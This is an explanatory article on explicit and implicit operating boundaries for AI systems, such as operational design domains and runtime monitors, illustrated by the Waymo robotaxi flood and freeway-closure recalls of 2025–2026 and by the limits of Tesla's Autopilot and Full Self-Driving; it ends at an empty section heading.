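# Explicit and implicit operating boundaries in AI systems

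## What an operating boundary is and why it must be checkable

An operating boundary is the edge of the conditions under which people have good reason to rely on a machine. Most machines have one. A ladder's label gives its maximum load, and a drone's manual gives the strongest wind in which to fly it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have them too. A driverless car may cope with dry city streets but not with snow, and a program that reads medical scans may need a sharp picture. A system's operating envelope is the full set of conditions under which someone has shown it to work well enough. Makers write some of the envelope's limits into a manual or into the software. Other limits are unwritten, often because nobody has thought of them.

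An AI system running outside its operating boundary seldom fails visibly. It keeps producing answers in the same format and at the same speed, but nobody has evidence any longer that they are right. This can continue for a long time because the output shows no sign of it.

### Why a test result holds only for the conditions tested

Suppose the makers of a phone app that names birds test it on 10,000 photographs that walkers took in daylight, and it names 9,900 of the birds correctly. Its 99% accuracy is an average over those photographs. A user who photographs an owl at dusk learns nothing from that figure about whether the app will name the owl correctly, unless there is a separate reason to think dusk makes no difference. The makers could have tested the app on photographs taken at dusk but didn't, and the user can't tell this from the percentage alone.

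Engineers' definitions include the same condition. *Concept Paper Issue 2* (EASA, 2024) is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn rules from examples. Its glossary defines reliability as the probability that an item does its job "under specified conditions" for a set period. Generalisation, the ability to do well on unseen data, also requires that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which roughly means the same kinds of case in the same proportions. Anything else is out of distribution, and EASA expects this to include data from another time or environment. So the bird app can generalise very well in this technical sense and still fail on an owl.

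Osborne and Hawkins write in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that a system can be shown to be safe only in a defined context. With an ordinary machine, they argue, a human operator watches for unexpected events and responds to them. Where developers of an autonomous system cannot rely on this, they must understand the hazardous situations before the system starts operating and describe its context more precisely.

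### The domain on paper and the conditions on the day

An operational design domain (ODD) is a developer's own statement of the conditions a system is designed for. The term comes from driving. J3016, the standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, defines the ODD as the conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". These conditions are described as "including, but not limited to" restrictions of environment, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Shakeri (2024) argues in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that this wording is too loose for safety work. J3016 leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so two engineering teams can interpret the same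 ODD differently.

EASA adapted the J3016 wording for aviation and defines operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain covers the conditions in which the whole AI-based system should work as intended. The ODD covers the machine-learned component inside that system in much finer detail. It consists of the operating parameters, their ranges and their distribution, and the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. The distribution is needed because the average error depends on how often each case occurs, and a range of altitudes, for example, only determines which cases can occur.

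The phrase "operational domain" can mean different things in work on cars and on aircraft. Shakeri uses it for the surroundings themselves, meaning all the terrain, weather and traffic that vehicles move through, and an ODD is the portion of it in which one particular vehicle can operate safely. EASA uses "operational domain" to mean a designed limit.

In either vocabulary, an ODD records what the developers intended, while the operating envelope depends on what they have shown, so a company can put night driving into its ODD after very little testing at night. Shakeri's worked example compares the ODD with the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The example permits a vehicle to operate on motorways, where the law bars pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. Shakeri turns each clause into an attribute with a set of possible values: road type (motorway, regional or rural), presence of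 a pedestrian (true or false) and speed (a number). At any time *t* and position (*x*, *y*), each of the statements "road type = motorway", "pedestrian = false" and "speed < 60 km/h" is either true or false. The vehicle is inside its domain while all three are true, and a computer with the right sensors can keep testing them as the vehicle moves.

The translation changes the meaning in two places. "Up to 60" includes 60 in ordinary English, but the formula excludes it. More seriously, the English sentence refers to roads where pedestrians are legally prohibited, while the attribute records whether a pedestrian is present. If a motorist walks along the hard shoulder after a breakdown, the prohibition still applies but the formula becomes false, and a car that checked only a map of motorways would keep driving.

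### Explicit and implicit boundaries

A boundary is explicit when someone has stated it precisely enough that a person or a program can check whether the current situation is inside it. It is implicit when good results depend on a condition that nobody states or checks. Many boundaries fall between the two. ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, gives the example of a motorway system whose operational design domain (ODD) is a four-lane divided road in dry conditions only. A map shows whether the road qualifies. "Dry" is harder to check because it is unclear whether a damp surface an hour after a shower counts, and which instrument should be used to decide.

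Suppose the software in such a car enforces the limit on road type: it reads the type from its map and will not engage on any type that isn't permitted. The maker also tells drivers in the handbook to use the system only in the dry, but nothing in the car measures water, so this limit works only if the driver has read the handbook and remembers it. The system also copes badly with low winter sun, but no one has noticed, so this limit will show up only when the system makes mistakes.

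A list of operating conditions needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, ASAM's format for ODDs that both people and machines can read. The restrictive mode excludes anything the developer did not specify, and the permissive mode includes it. A list that never mentions fog therefore forbids fog in the first mode and allows it in the second. The restrictive mode is more cautious and makes it easier to say who is at fault when a vehicle drives into fog. But the restriction alone does not keep a vehicle out of fog if the vehicle cannot detect it.

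A description of the operating boundary that only testers can use is less useful than one the vehicle can also use while driving. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed an operating envelope specification, a structured description of the driving environment that builds on the operational design domain (ODD). NIST wants testers and certifiers to use it, and expects the automated vehicle itself to need the same information while driving.

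### Four kinds of boundary

Most limits on an AI system concern its surroundings, its sensors, its confidence or its beliefs about the world, and a user learns something different from each kind.

An environmental condition is a feature of the surroundings, such as rain, light or road type. A robot lawnmower that its maker tested only on dry grass may slide after a storm. Someone who knows this limit can look outside to see whether the test results apply that day. This check doesn't rule out failures, since on a dry day the mower can still run over a hedgehog at whatever rate the tests found.

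Sensor visibility means that the inputs carry enough information for the task. A phone with face unlock may fail to recognise its owner in ordinary surroundings because sun cream on the lens has made the picture useless. When visibility fails, the output has little to do with the actual case, however good the system's record. Visibility is often easier to check than the weather, because a program can examine the input itself for blur or glare, but it has to repeat the check for every new input.

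The third limit applies to a score the model produces. A photo album may attach a friend's name to a face only when the match score exceeds 0.9. Here 0.9 is the confidence threshold, the score above which the system shows or acts on an output. The score measures how strongly the model favours an answer. It can be read as the probability that the answer is right only after someone has compared scores with outcomes on similar pictures. On out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data used in training and testing, a wrong answer can get a high score, so a threshold is a poor substitute for checking the light or the lens.

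A state assumption is something that the system or its operator takes to be true of the world or of the system itself. For example, a navigation app may plan a route over a bridge that closed yesterday. The route is useless even though the calculation is correct and the signal is strong. Checking the quality of the input or raising the threshold would not have helped, because the mistake is the assumption that the bridge is open. The user needs to know when someone last confirmed that assumption and what they checked it against.

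### Five questions for any boundary

The University of York, in its guidance on autonomous vehicles, asks developers to show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. Broken into smaller steps, the same demand fits any AI system and any one of its limits:

1. Has anyone stated the boundary?
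2. Can anyone measure it? "Heavy rain" fails. "More than 10 millimetres an hour" passes, if there is a gauge where the system works.
3. Does anything check it in operation? The check may fall to a person or to a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches whether the system is still inside its envelope.
4. Does crossing it trigger an action? The system may abstain, which means that it declines to answer or act and hands the case to a person or a safe fallback. A warning light that nobody has to heed scarcely counts.
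5. Did anyone test behaviour at its edge?

A handbook warning typically earns a yes to the first question and sometimes the second, and then the answers stop.

Engineers of automated driving have thought hardest about what a system should do when it crosses its operating boundary. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) jointly prepared the international edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). It uses "fallback" for the response when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD) or a system fails. If the trip cannot continue, the fallback ends in a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, for instance on the road shoulder. At Level 3 of the six levels of driving automation, the system asks a person in the vehicle to take over and can keep driving for at least several seconds while waiting. At Level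 4, it has to be able to reach the stop on its own. The standard allows the system to operate briefly outside its ODD while it does so, because a car that meets a flooded surface or a snow shower has to brake and steer in the water or snow.

Those few seconds are why it matters how a system behaves at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). In *Setting AI in context* (2022), an interview study with practitioners in automated driving, most interviewees wanted developers to describe a further domain beyond the ODD, in which the system performs less well but still safely. Osborne and Hawkins similarly propose a reduced domain in which the machine may continue under restrictions. Developers who have tested only the middle of the ODD do not know whether such a domain exists.

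### What a check is worth

Suppose a system makes errors on 1% of cases inside its envelope and 20% of cases outside it, and 5% of its cases fall outside. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. Cases outside the envelope contribute 1.00 of those 1.95 points, so 5% of cases produce about half of all errors. A developer who tested only inside the envelope would honestly report 1%, but users would see nearly twice that rate. If a hard winter raised the share of outside cases to 20%, the error rate would rise to 4.8% without any change to the system.

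Now add a monitor that catches 80% of the outside cases and wrongly stops 2% of the inside ones. For 10,000 cases:

| | Cases | Errors without monitor | Refused by monitor | Acted on | Errors with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 9,500 | 95 | 190 | 9,310 | 93 |
| Outside | 500 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 195 | 590 | 9,410 | 113 |

The error rate on the cases the system acts on falls from 1.95% to about 1.2%, and the system refuses 5.9% of cases. It would have handled about 508 of the 590 refused cases correctly, so someone must deal with roughly seven refusals for each error avoided. A refusal does little harm if a clerk only has to look at a form, but it may do more if a vehicle stops in traffic.

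The calculation assumes that the outside cases the monitor misses are no more error-prone than the ones it catches. This may not hold in practice, because an input that looks ordinary enough to get past the monitor may also look ordinary enough to mislead the model, especially if both depend on the same camera. If the system got half of the missed cases wrong instead of a fifth, the error rate would be about 1.5%. In the worst case, all 100 outside errors fall among the 100 missed cases. The monitor then stops 400 outside cases that the system would have gotten right, and the error rate on the remaining cases is 2.05%, slightly worse than with no monitor. Reports of a monitor's catch rate should therefore also describe which cases it misses.

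### Why no list is complete

EASA asks applicants to show that their ODD is complete, with evidence from all the relevant operating conditions. Stefani et al. (2026) see a gap between that demand and the usual ODD, which is often only a list. Part of the difficulty is that ten conditions with five levels each have 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, and nobody tests them all. The combinations matter because conditions interact. A camera may handle rain and darkness separately but lose the lane markings when it rains at night. A list that gives a separate range for each condition permits every combination within those ranges, including untested ones.

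Some interactions are easy to foresee, such as the way a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. Others, involving processes like weather, are "almost impossible to define beforehand", according to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. They instead draw the boundary afterwards, using conditions recorded during operation. A new condition's similarity to each recorded condition falls with distance, and the new condition counts as inside the boundary if its combined similarity to the records passes a threshold. They tested the method on artificial benchmarks and one aviation case. It can detect interactions that no expert wrote down, but only among variables that were recorded.

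Osborne and Hawkins add that developers often cannot know early on which conditions belong in the list. Moisture, for example, may matter to a robot as water on the floor or as droplets on the lens. Which one it needs to detect depends on its tyres and camera, which the designers may not have chosen yet. Listing everything at the outset buries the analysis in detail, so they recommend starting with a coarse list and adding to it as safety analysis shows the need. Even then, they think the machine will inevitably move outside the listed conditions at some point. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers usually choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain, yet the safety argument then requires them to specify it.

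Some boundaries are discovered only after a failure. EASA's glossary distinguishes outliers from novelties. An outlier lies outside the stated range of at least one parameter, so a program can detect it by checking the stated ranges. A novelty lies inside every stated range but should have counted as outside, because the developers left out a parameter, so this check cannot detect it. Once someone has analysed the case, the developers can add the missing parameter so that a monitor can measure it.

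## Waymo robotaxis: flooded roads, closed lanes and dark traffic lights

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company discovered several of its cars' limits only after the cars had exceeded them, first in a power cut, then in floodwater, and then in closed freeway lanes.

Most of the detail about the floods and the freeways comes from recall filings. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in a vehicle on US roads has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns all the affected cars and carries out its recalls by changing their software, their maps, or the roads and conditions in which it lets them drive. The filings are Waymo's own short accounts and give little detail about how the software selected a manoeuvre.

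### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco, December 2025

Drivers in California must treat a junction with dead traffic lights as an all-way stop. In December 2025 widespread power cuts knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and SFist, a local news site, reports that some Waymo cars stalled and contributed to gridlock in parts of the city. Waymo blamed an overwhelmed crew of human monitors, saying its cars were all requesting "confirmations" from the control centre at once about how to proceed through junctions without working signals.

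The cars had therefore detected the problem, and their response makes sense for one car at one broken light. The car waits a few seconds for a person to confirm that it may go. But in a power cut, every car in the area requests the same confirmation.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 cars are on the road and ten people answer their requests for help, taking 30 seconds per request. The crew can handle 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day each car needs help once every five hours, which makes 200 requests an hour, and hardly any car waits. When the traffic lights fail, each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 3,000 requests an hour, so a queue forms and grows until only 400 cars are moving. Those cars send 1,200 requests an hour, the most the crew can handle, while the other 600 wait about half an hour each.

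Hiring more people would be expensive, and doubling the staff from ten to twenty would still leave about 200 cars waiting for five minutes each. It would help more if the cars could handle three out of four dark junctions on their own. Each car would then need a person every 80 minutes, requests would fall to 750 an hour, and the original ten people could keep up.

By Waymo's account, it had not set a limit on the ratio of cars on the road to people free to answer them. A car cannot see this ratio with its cameras. Each car relied on the state assumption that somebody would reply soon, which was sound as long as the cars' difficulties were unrelated. The people running the fleet would have had to apply such a limit, and they could have sent out fewer cars or brought some in as the outage spread.

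The stable stop that J3016 requires of a Level 4 car is usually harmless on a road shoulder, but in a traffic lane during a blackout, each stopped car is one more obstacle for other traffic, including fire engines. A developer who assesses the stop one car at a time will miss this cumulative effect.

### Floodwater in San Antonio, 20 April 2026

Four months later, on 20 April 2026, a Waymo car made the opposite mistake. The car, which was empty, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". SFist reports that the water swept it into a creek.

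Waymo says its cars "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads when they detect a flooded lane that they may be unable to cross. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had this defect.

In this case, Waymo had anticipated flooding, and its software checked for it and detected it, but had no rule to keep the car from continuing. Many other boundary failures begin with a condition that nobody anticipated or that no sensor could detect.

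Slowing down is a reasonable first step because it gives the sensors more time to measure the water and leaves the car able to turn round. But the software still has to choose between stopping and driving through before the car reaches the water. In Waymo's account of 20 April, the car detected the water, slowed and proceeded. The account mentions neither that choice nor a request to the remote crew, though cars in San Francisco had stopped at a dead traffic light and waited for the crew to respond.

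Suppose that driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping needlessly. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road, because the driver behind may not brake in time. If that makes it five times as bad, the threshold rises to 5 in 55, or about 9%. This may partly explain why the defect affected only higher-speed roads, although Waymo gives no reason. Even 9% is low, and the chance is probably higher for water that the software has already classed as potentially impassable.

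On the day of the accident, Waymo made an interim change to its cars' "approved scope of operation" to exclude more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded fast road. It used weather-related controls and changed the maps that the cars use. This kind of limit is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge the depth of any particular stretch of water. But it is only a proxy for flooding, so it keeps cars off roads that turn out to be dry and does not cover a burst water main on a sunny day. As described, the change also did not affect what a car does once it has detected deep water.

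The final remedy was still outstanding in May. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, lists it as not supplied and requires an amended report. The interim weather restrictions may not have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. CBS News does not say when these incidents happened, so some may have come before the restrictions.

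### Construction zones on freeways, April to June 2026

In November 2025 Waymo added freeways to its service in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. During 2026 its cars drove into closed lanes or construction zones on freeways at least 24 times. Details of the first 13 incidents come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another of Waymo's own filings, which the company amended on 2 July. Details of the other 11 come from two press reports on the November recall, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

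| Dates in 2026 | Entries | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved awareness of closures and the response to them |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June, began to return to freeways on 25 June |
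| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Changed the scope of operation to reduce exposure to closures |
| 9 November | 3 | Drove through coned-off roadworks | Halted freeway rides in every market |

In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the signs that closed the ramps. The closures were planned in advance, so somebody had a schedule that could have been used to check whether a ramp was open before the cars set off. Waymo says the Bay Area entries happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It does not state how many of the seven cars each cause applied to.

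The two causes need different repairs. A car that fails to recognise a row of cones needs better perception, but one that recognises the cones and drives between them anyway has the same defect as the car in San Antonio. Its software detected the limit but did not treat it as binding.

Planning software often gives each possible path penalty points and chooses the path with the lowest total. Suppose, in a simplified version, that entering a closed lane adds 10 points, a collision adds 100, and the software sees a 20% chance of hitting debris in the open lane. Staying in the open lane then scores 20 points, so the car moves into the closed lane, perhaps towards road workers. If the penalty for entering a closed lane were 50, the car would stay in its lane and brake. A developer could ban closed lanes altogether, but then a car about to hit a stopped lorry could not swerve into an empty closed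 lane, as a sensible human driver might. So there is a case for using a penalty instead of a ban, provided that somebody has tested whether the penalty is the right size. Waymo has not described its planner in the filing, and the real one is certainly more complicated, but the phrase "inappropriately prioritizing" suggests a mistake of this type.

Elliot Slade, a passenger, described one such entry to CBS News in May. He said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up". Police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

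The June recall covered all 3,871 fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway operation. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them properly against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier, and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had already entered a construction zone.

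Remote help is less useful on a freeway than at a junction where the traffic lights are out. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second, so if a person needs ten seconds to understand the scene and reply, the car will have travelled 290 metres, unless it has stopped in fast traffic to wait.

### The November entries and California's restriction

Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and the company extended freeway service to Austin in September. Eight more entries followed between 1 October and 6 November. Infobae reports that Waymo then changed its scope of operation to keep cars away from freeway closures, but that three cars drove through coned-off roadworks three days later, on 9 November.

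California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo on 11 November from operating or testing cars without a driver on any California freeway, and announced the ban on 17 November. It applies to both of Waymo's relevant permits, for deployment and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). State rules of April 2026 allow the DMV to restrict a permit in this way, so Waymo could keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

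The DMV's reason was that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept driving into construction zones with workers and equipment. It cited two recent events. In one, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in what is known as a traffic break. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

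Press accounts disagree about when the Burlingame entry happened. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* puts the three cars on Route 101 on 5 November, and SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* gives the same date. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the 9 November entries in the recall documents. The later date is worse for Waymo because the company had already narrowed the scope by then. On either date, the entry came after the June software, and the DMV stressed that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

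To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Until then, the state bars the cars from every freeway lane to keep them out of the few that are closed, which Waymo's own measures had twice failed to do. The restriction is blunt, but anyone with a map can check whether the cars comply with it.

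Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway rides. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets and said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes. Rivers puts the total at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo attributed the entries to unusual circumstances and said it was still working on a remedy. At the end of November the only measure in place was to stay off freeways.

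"Unusual" is hard to reconcile with 11 entries in 40 days. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety, had raised a related complaint about the earlier freeway recall. Koopman asked why Waymo's quick fixes had not been recalls from the start, since the company ended up acknowledging safety defects, and how many other quick fixes the public had never heard of. Waymo told reporters in June that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified state and federal regulators before it filed the recall. But the April restrictions had ended by the time seven cars drove between the cones on 18 May. Waymo had lifted this operating boundary on the basis of a fix, and the evidence that the fix was insufficient came from its cars driving on public roads.

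Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, concerning how its cars follow an officer's directions. One car had been following an officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. An instruction to stop still applies when the car can't see the officer who gave it, so the software has to retain the officer's last signal. Waymo had completed a software update to do this on 6 November.

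### What the published lists of conditions could have done

Flooding and roadworks are well-known driving hazards. In 2020 BSI, the British standards body, published PAS 1883, which gives developers a common list of attributes for describing an operational design domain. It groups them under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself. The list includes standing water and flooded roadways as road surface conditions, and road works as temporary structures. The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, has the same three groups. A dead traffic light fits this scheme less easily, because the junction is still where the map shows it and only the state of its equipment has changed.

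Both documents supply headings, such as "flooded roadway", and each developer fills in whether its vehicle may operate under each heading and up to what value. Neither document binds Waymo or sets limits, so "flooded roadway" comes without a depth. Marking it "not permitted" stops a car only if that entry triggers a manoeuvre, and in San Antonio the manoeuvre was missing.

Roadworks pose a different problem because a taxi company cannot exclude them. Cities always have some, and a car has to be able to drive past a trench with cones around it. The operational design domain (ODD) should therefore list roadworks as permitted, but that entry does not distinguish a car that passes the cones on the correct side from one that drives between them. The missing limit concerned what a car may do near a closure. An ODD has no natural place for such a limit because it describes surroundings. A developer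 has to write the limit as a rule of behaviour and then test that rule against the software's other priorities.

Dark traffic lights are similar. A company may reasonably let its cars drive through intersections where the lights are out, on condition that remote staff can answer the cars' requests for help. The description should then include that condition and a number for it, which only the operator can supply.

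### The safety record and the price of stopping

Despite these problems, Waymo's cars are relatively safe, with few significant injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

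A rate per million miles mostly describes ordinary driving. Waymo says it makes more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. At that pace it would have made about 2.9 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, so 11 entries into closed lanes amount to roughly one for every 260,000 trips. Judging how well the cars handle closures requires the number of freeway closures they came across, which neither Waymo nor the DMV has published. Entering 11 of 100,000 closures would probably be better than people do, while entering 11 of 200 would mean getting about one in eighteen wrong.

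The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Eleven entries without a crash would be expected if crashes in closed lanes were very rare, but would also happen about one time in twenty if each entry carried a 24% chance of a crash.

Waymo's cars have also caused problems by stopping too readily. SFist points to a video of an earlier Waymo car halting in the middle of traffic over a small puddle, and suggests that the later practice of slowing without stopping was an over-correction. That is a guess, though a plausible one. SlashGear mentions reports that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive so that the cars would drive more confidently. Keeping the cars off freeways can also make trips slow. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles were complaining about slow journeys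 before the cars could use freeways.

The same tension arises with school buses. US drivers must stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars stopped or began to stop, but in some circumstances drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in the arm. In the same passage, Waymo mentions features designed to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that a measure against blocking the road contributed to the cars leaving too early. Waymo updated the software late in 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

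## Tesla driver assistance: a road limit in the manual and a visibility limit in software

Waymo's taxis have no driver, so the company alone has to keep them within their limits, whereas Tesla shares that job with a driver. Tesla's driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over whenever something goes wrong. The systems are therefore Level 2 on the SAE scale. The SAE standard requires a Level 3 system to prompt its driver to take over, but not a Level 2 system, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be supervising the whole time.

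Tesla has sold two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which holds the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also follows a route through city streets. The manual limited Autopilot to certain types of road, but Tesla did not enforce that limit in the car. FSD has a visibility limit, which software checks while the car is moving. Federal investigators suspect that the check does not work properly.

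### Autosteer on roads with cross traffic

Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autosteer on limited-access highways, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and no traffic crosses. The car also let them switch it on along roads with junctions and driveways. Tesla could have prevented this, since a satellite receiver and a map are enough to tell the two kinds of road apart. In 2017 General Motors launched a rival system, Super Cruise, that engaged only on divided highways the company had mapped.

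On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was turning across its path. On 1 March 2019, a Model 3 did much the same in Delray Beach, Florida, about ten seconds after its driver had switched Autopilot on. Both crashes killed the driver and happened on roads with cross traffic.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, gave similar explanations for the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. Each time the lorry driver had failed to give way, and the Tesla driver was not watching the road because he relied too heavily on the automation. After Williston the Board also criticised Tesla's design, which let a driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's own guidance ruled out. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and other carmakers build in safeguards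 that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. After Delray Beach it criticised Tesla for not limiting Autopilot in this way.

Tesla answered that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. J3016 partly supports this, since it leaves the decision to engage a Level 2 system to the driver. A driver can also see a junction that the map has missed. But the argument depends on the driver knowing the limit and continuing to watch the road. At Williston, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

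Pressure from NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, led to a recall. The agency began investigating in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles. Tesla filed the recall in December 2023 after discussions with the agency, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It covered 2,031,220 cars. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. In the defect report, which NHTSA quotes, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

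The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off. According to the wording Teslarati quotes, the update would also add checks on drivers who use Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, and suspend those who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Autosteer therefore still worked on roads outside its stated limit, with more supervision of the driver, although the NTSB had asked for a restriction on the system itself.

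In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) cites at least 20 crashes in cars that already had it. That number alone shows little, since two million cars would have some crashes even after a good fix. NHTSA's test is stronger evidence. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when driver warnings began between cars with and without the update. F&I and Showroom's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) also reports that part of the remedy required the driver to opt in and that the driver could reverse it.

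By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Digital Trends points out that this figure measures how many cars received the fix, not whether it worked. The site's October 2026 chronology gives no outcome for the inquiry. The argument that the driver alone is responsible has lost ground in court. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for another Autopilot crash from 2019, with a verdict of about $243 million, and a federal judge upheld it in February 2026.

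### Checking a camera with the same camera

Unlike the location of a road, visibility can change within seconds, and the cameras that must detect the change are also impaired by it. Tesla's cars once combined cameras with radar. Radar works by timing the echoes of radio waves, so sun glare does not blind it, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect a camera. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar in favour of cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. At the same time it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which must recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. Tesla sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update.

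This is a runtime monitor as defined in the opening section, and it has the weakness described there because it uses images from the same lens as the driving software. Some problems are easy to detect from these images. Mud on the lens leaves a blurred patch that stays still while the scene moves. Direct sun turns part of the image solid white, and a program can count the white pixels.

Fog is a harder case because a result of "no vehicle ahead" can mean either that nothing is there or that the camera cannot see what is there. An object's contrast with its background shrinks by a roughly constant factor for each metre of fog between it and the camera. If contrast halves every 20 metres and the software needs at least 5% to detect an object, a dark lorry with 80% contrast at close range disappears after four halvings, at 80 metres. A grey car that starts at 20% disappears after two, at 40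 metres. At 60 metres the software would detect the lorry but miss the car, and an image of the road with the car on it would look almost the same as an image of an empty road.

To distinguish an empty road from an undetected vehicle, a monitor needs some evidence that the system would have detected a vehicle if one were there. It could look for things that ought to be visible, such as lane markings 80 metres ahead or a road sign on the map, and treat their absence as a sign of reduced visibility. It could also learn from labelled pictures what fog, glare and dust look like. Tesla seems to have used the second method, at least in part. NHTSA refers to two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and has asked for the training data and classification threshold of each. A monitor trained this way has its own operating envelope, and one trained on pale desert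 dust may miss dark smoke from a field fire.

### Nine crashes in glare, dust and fog

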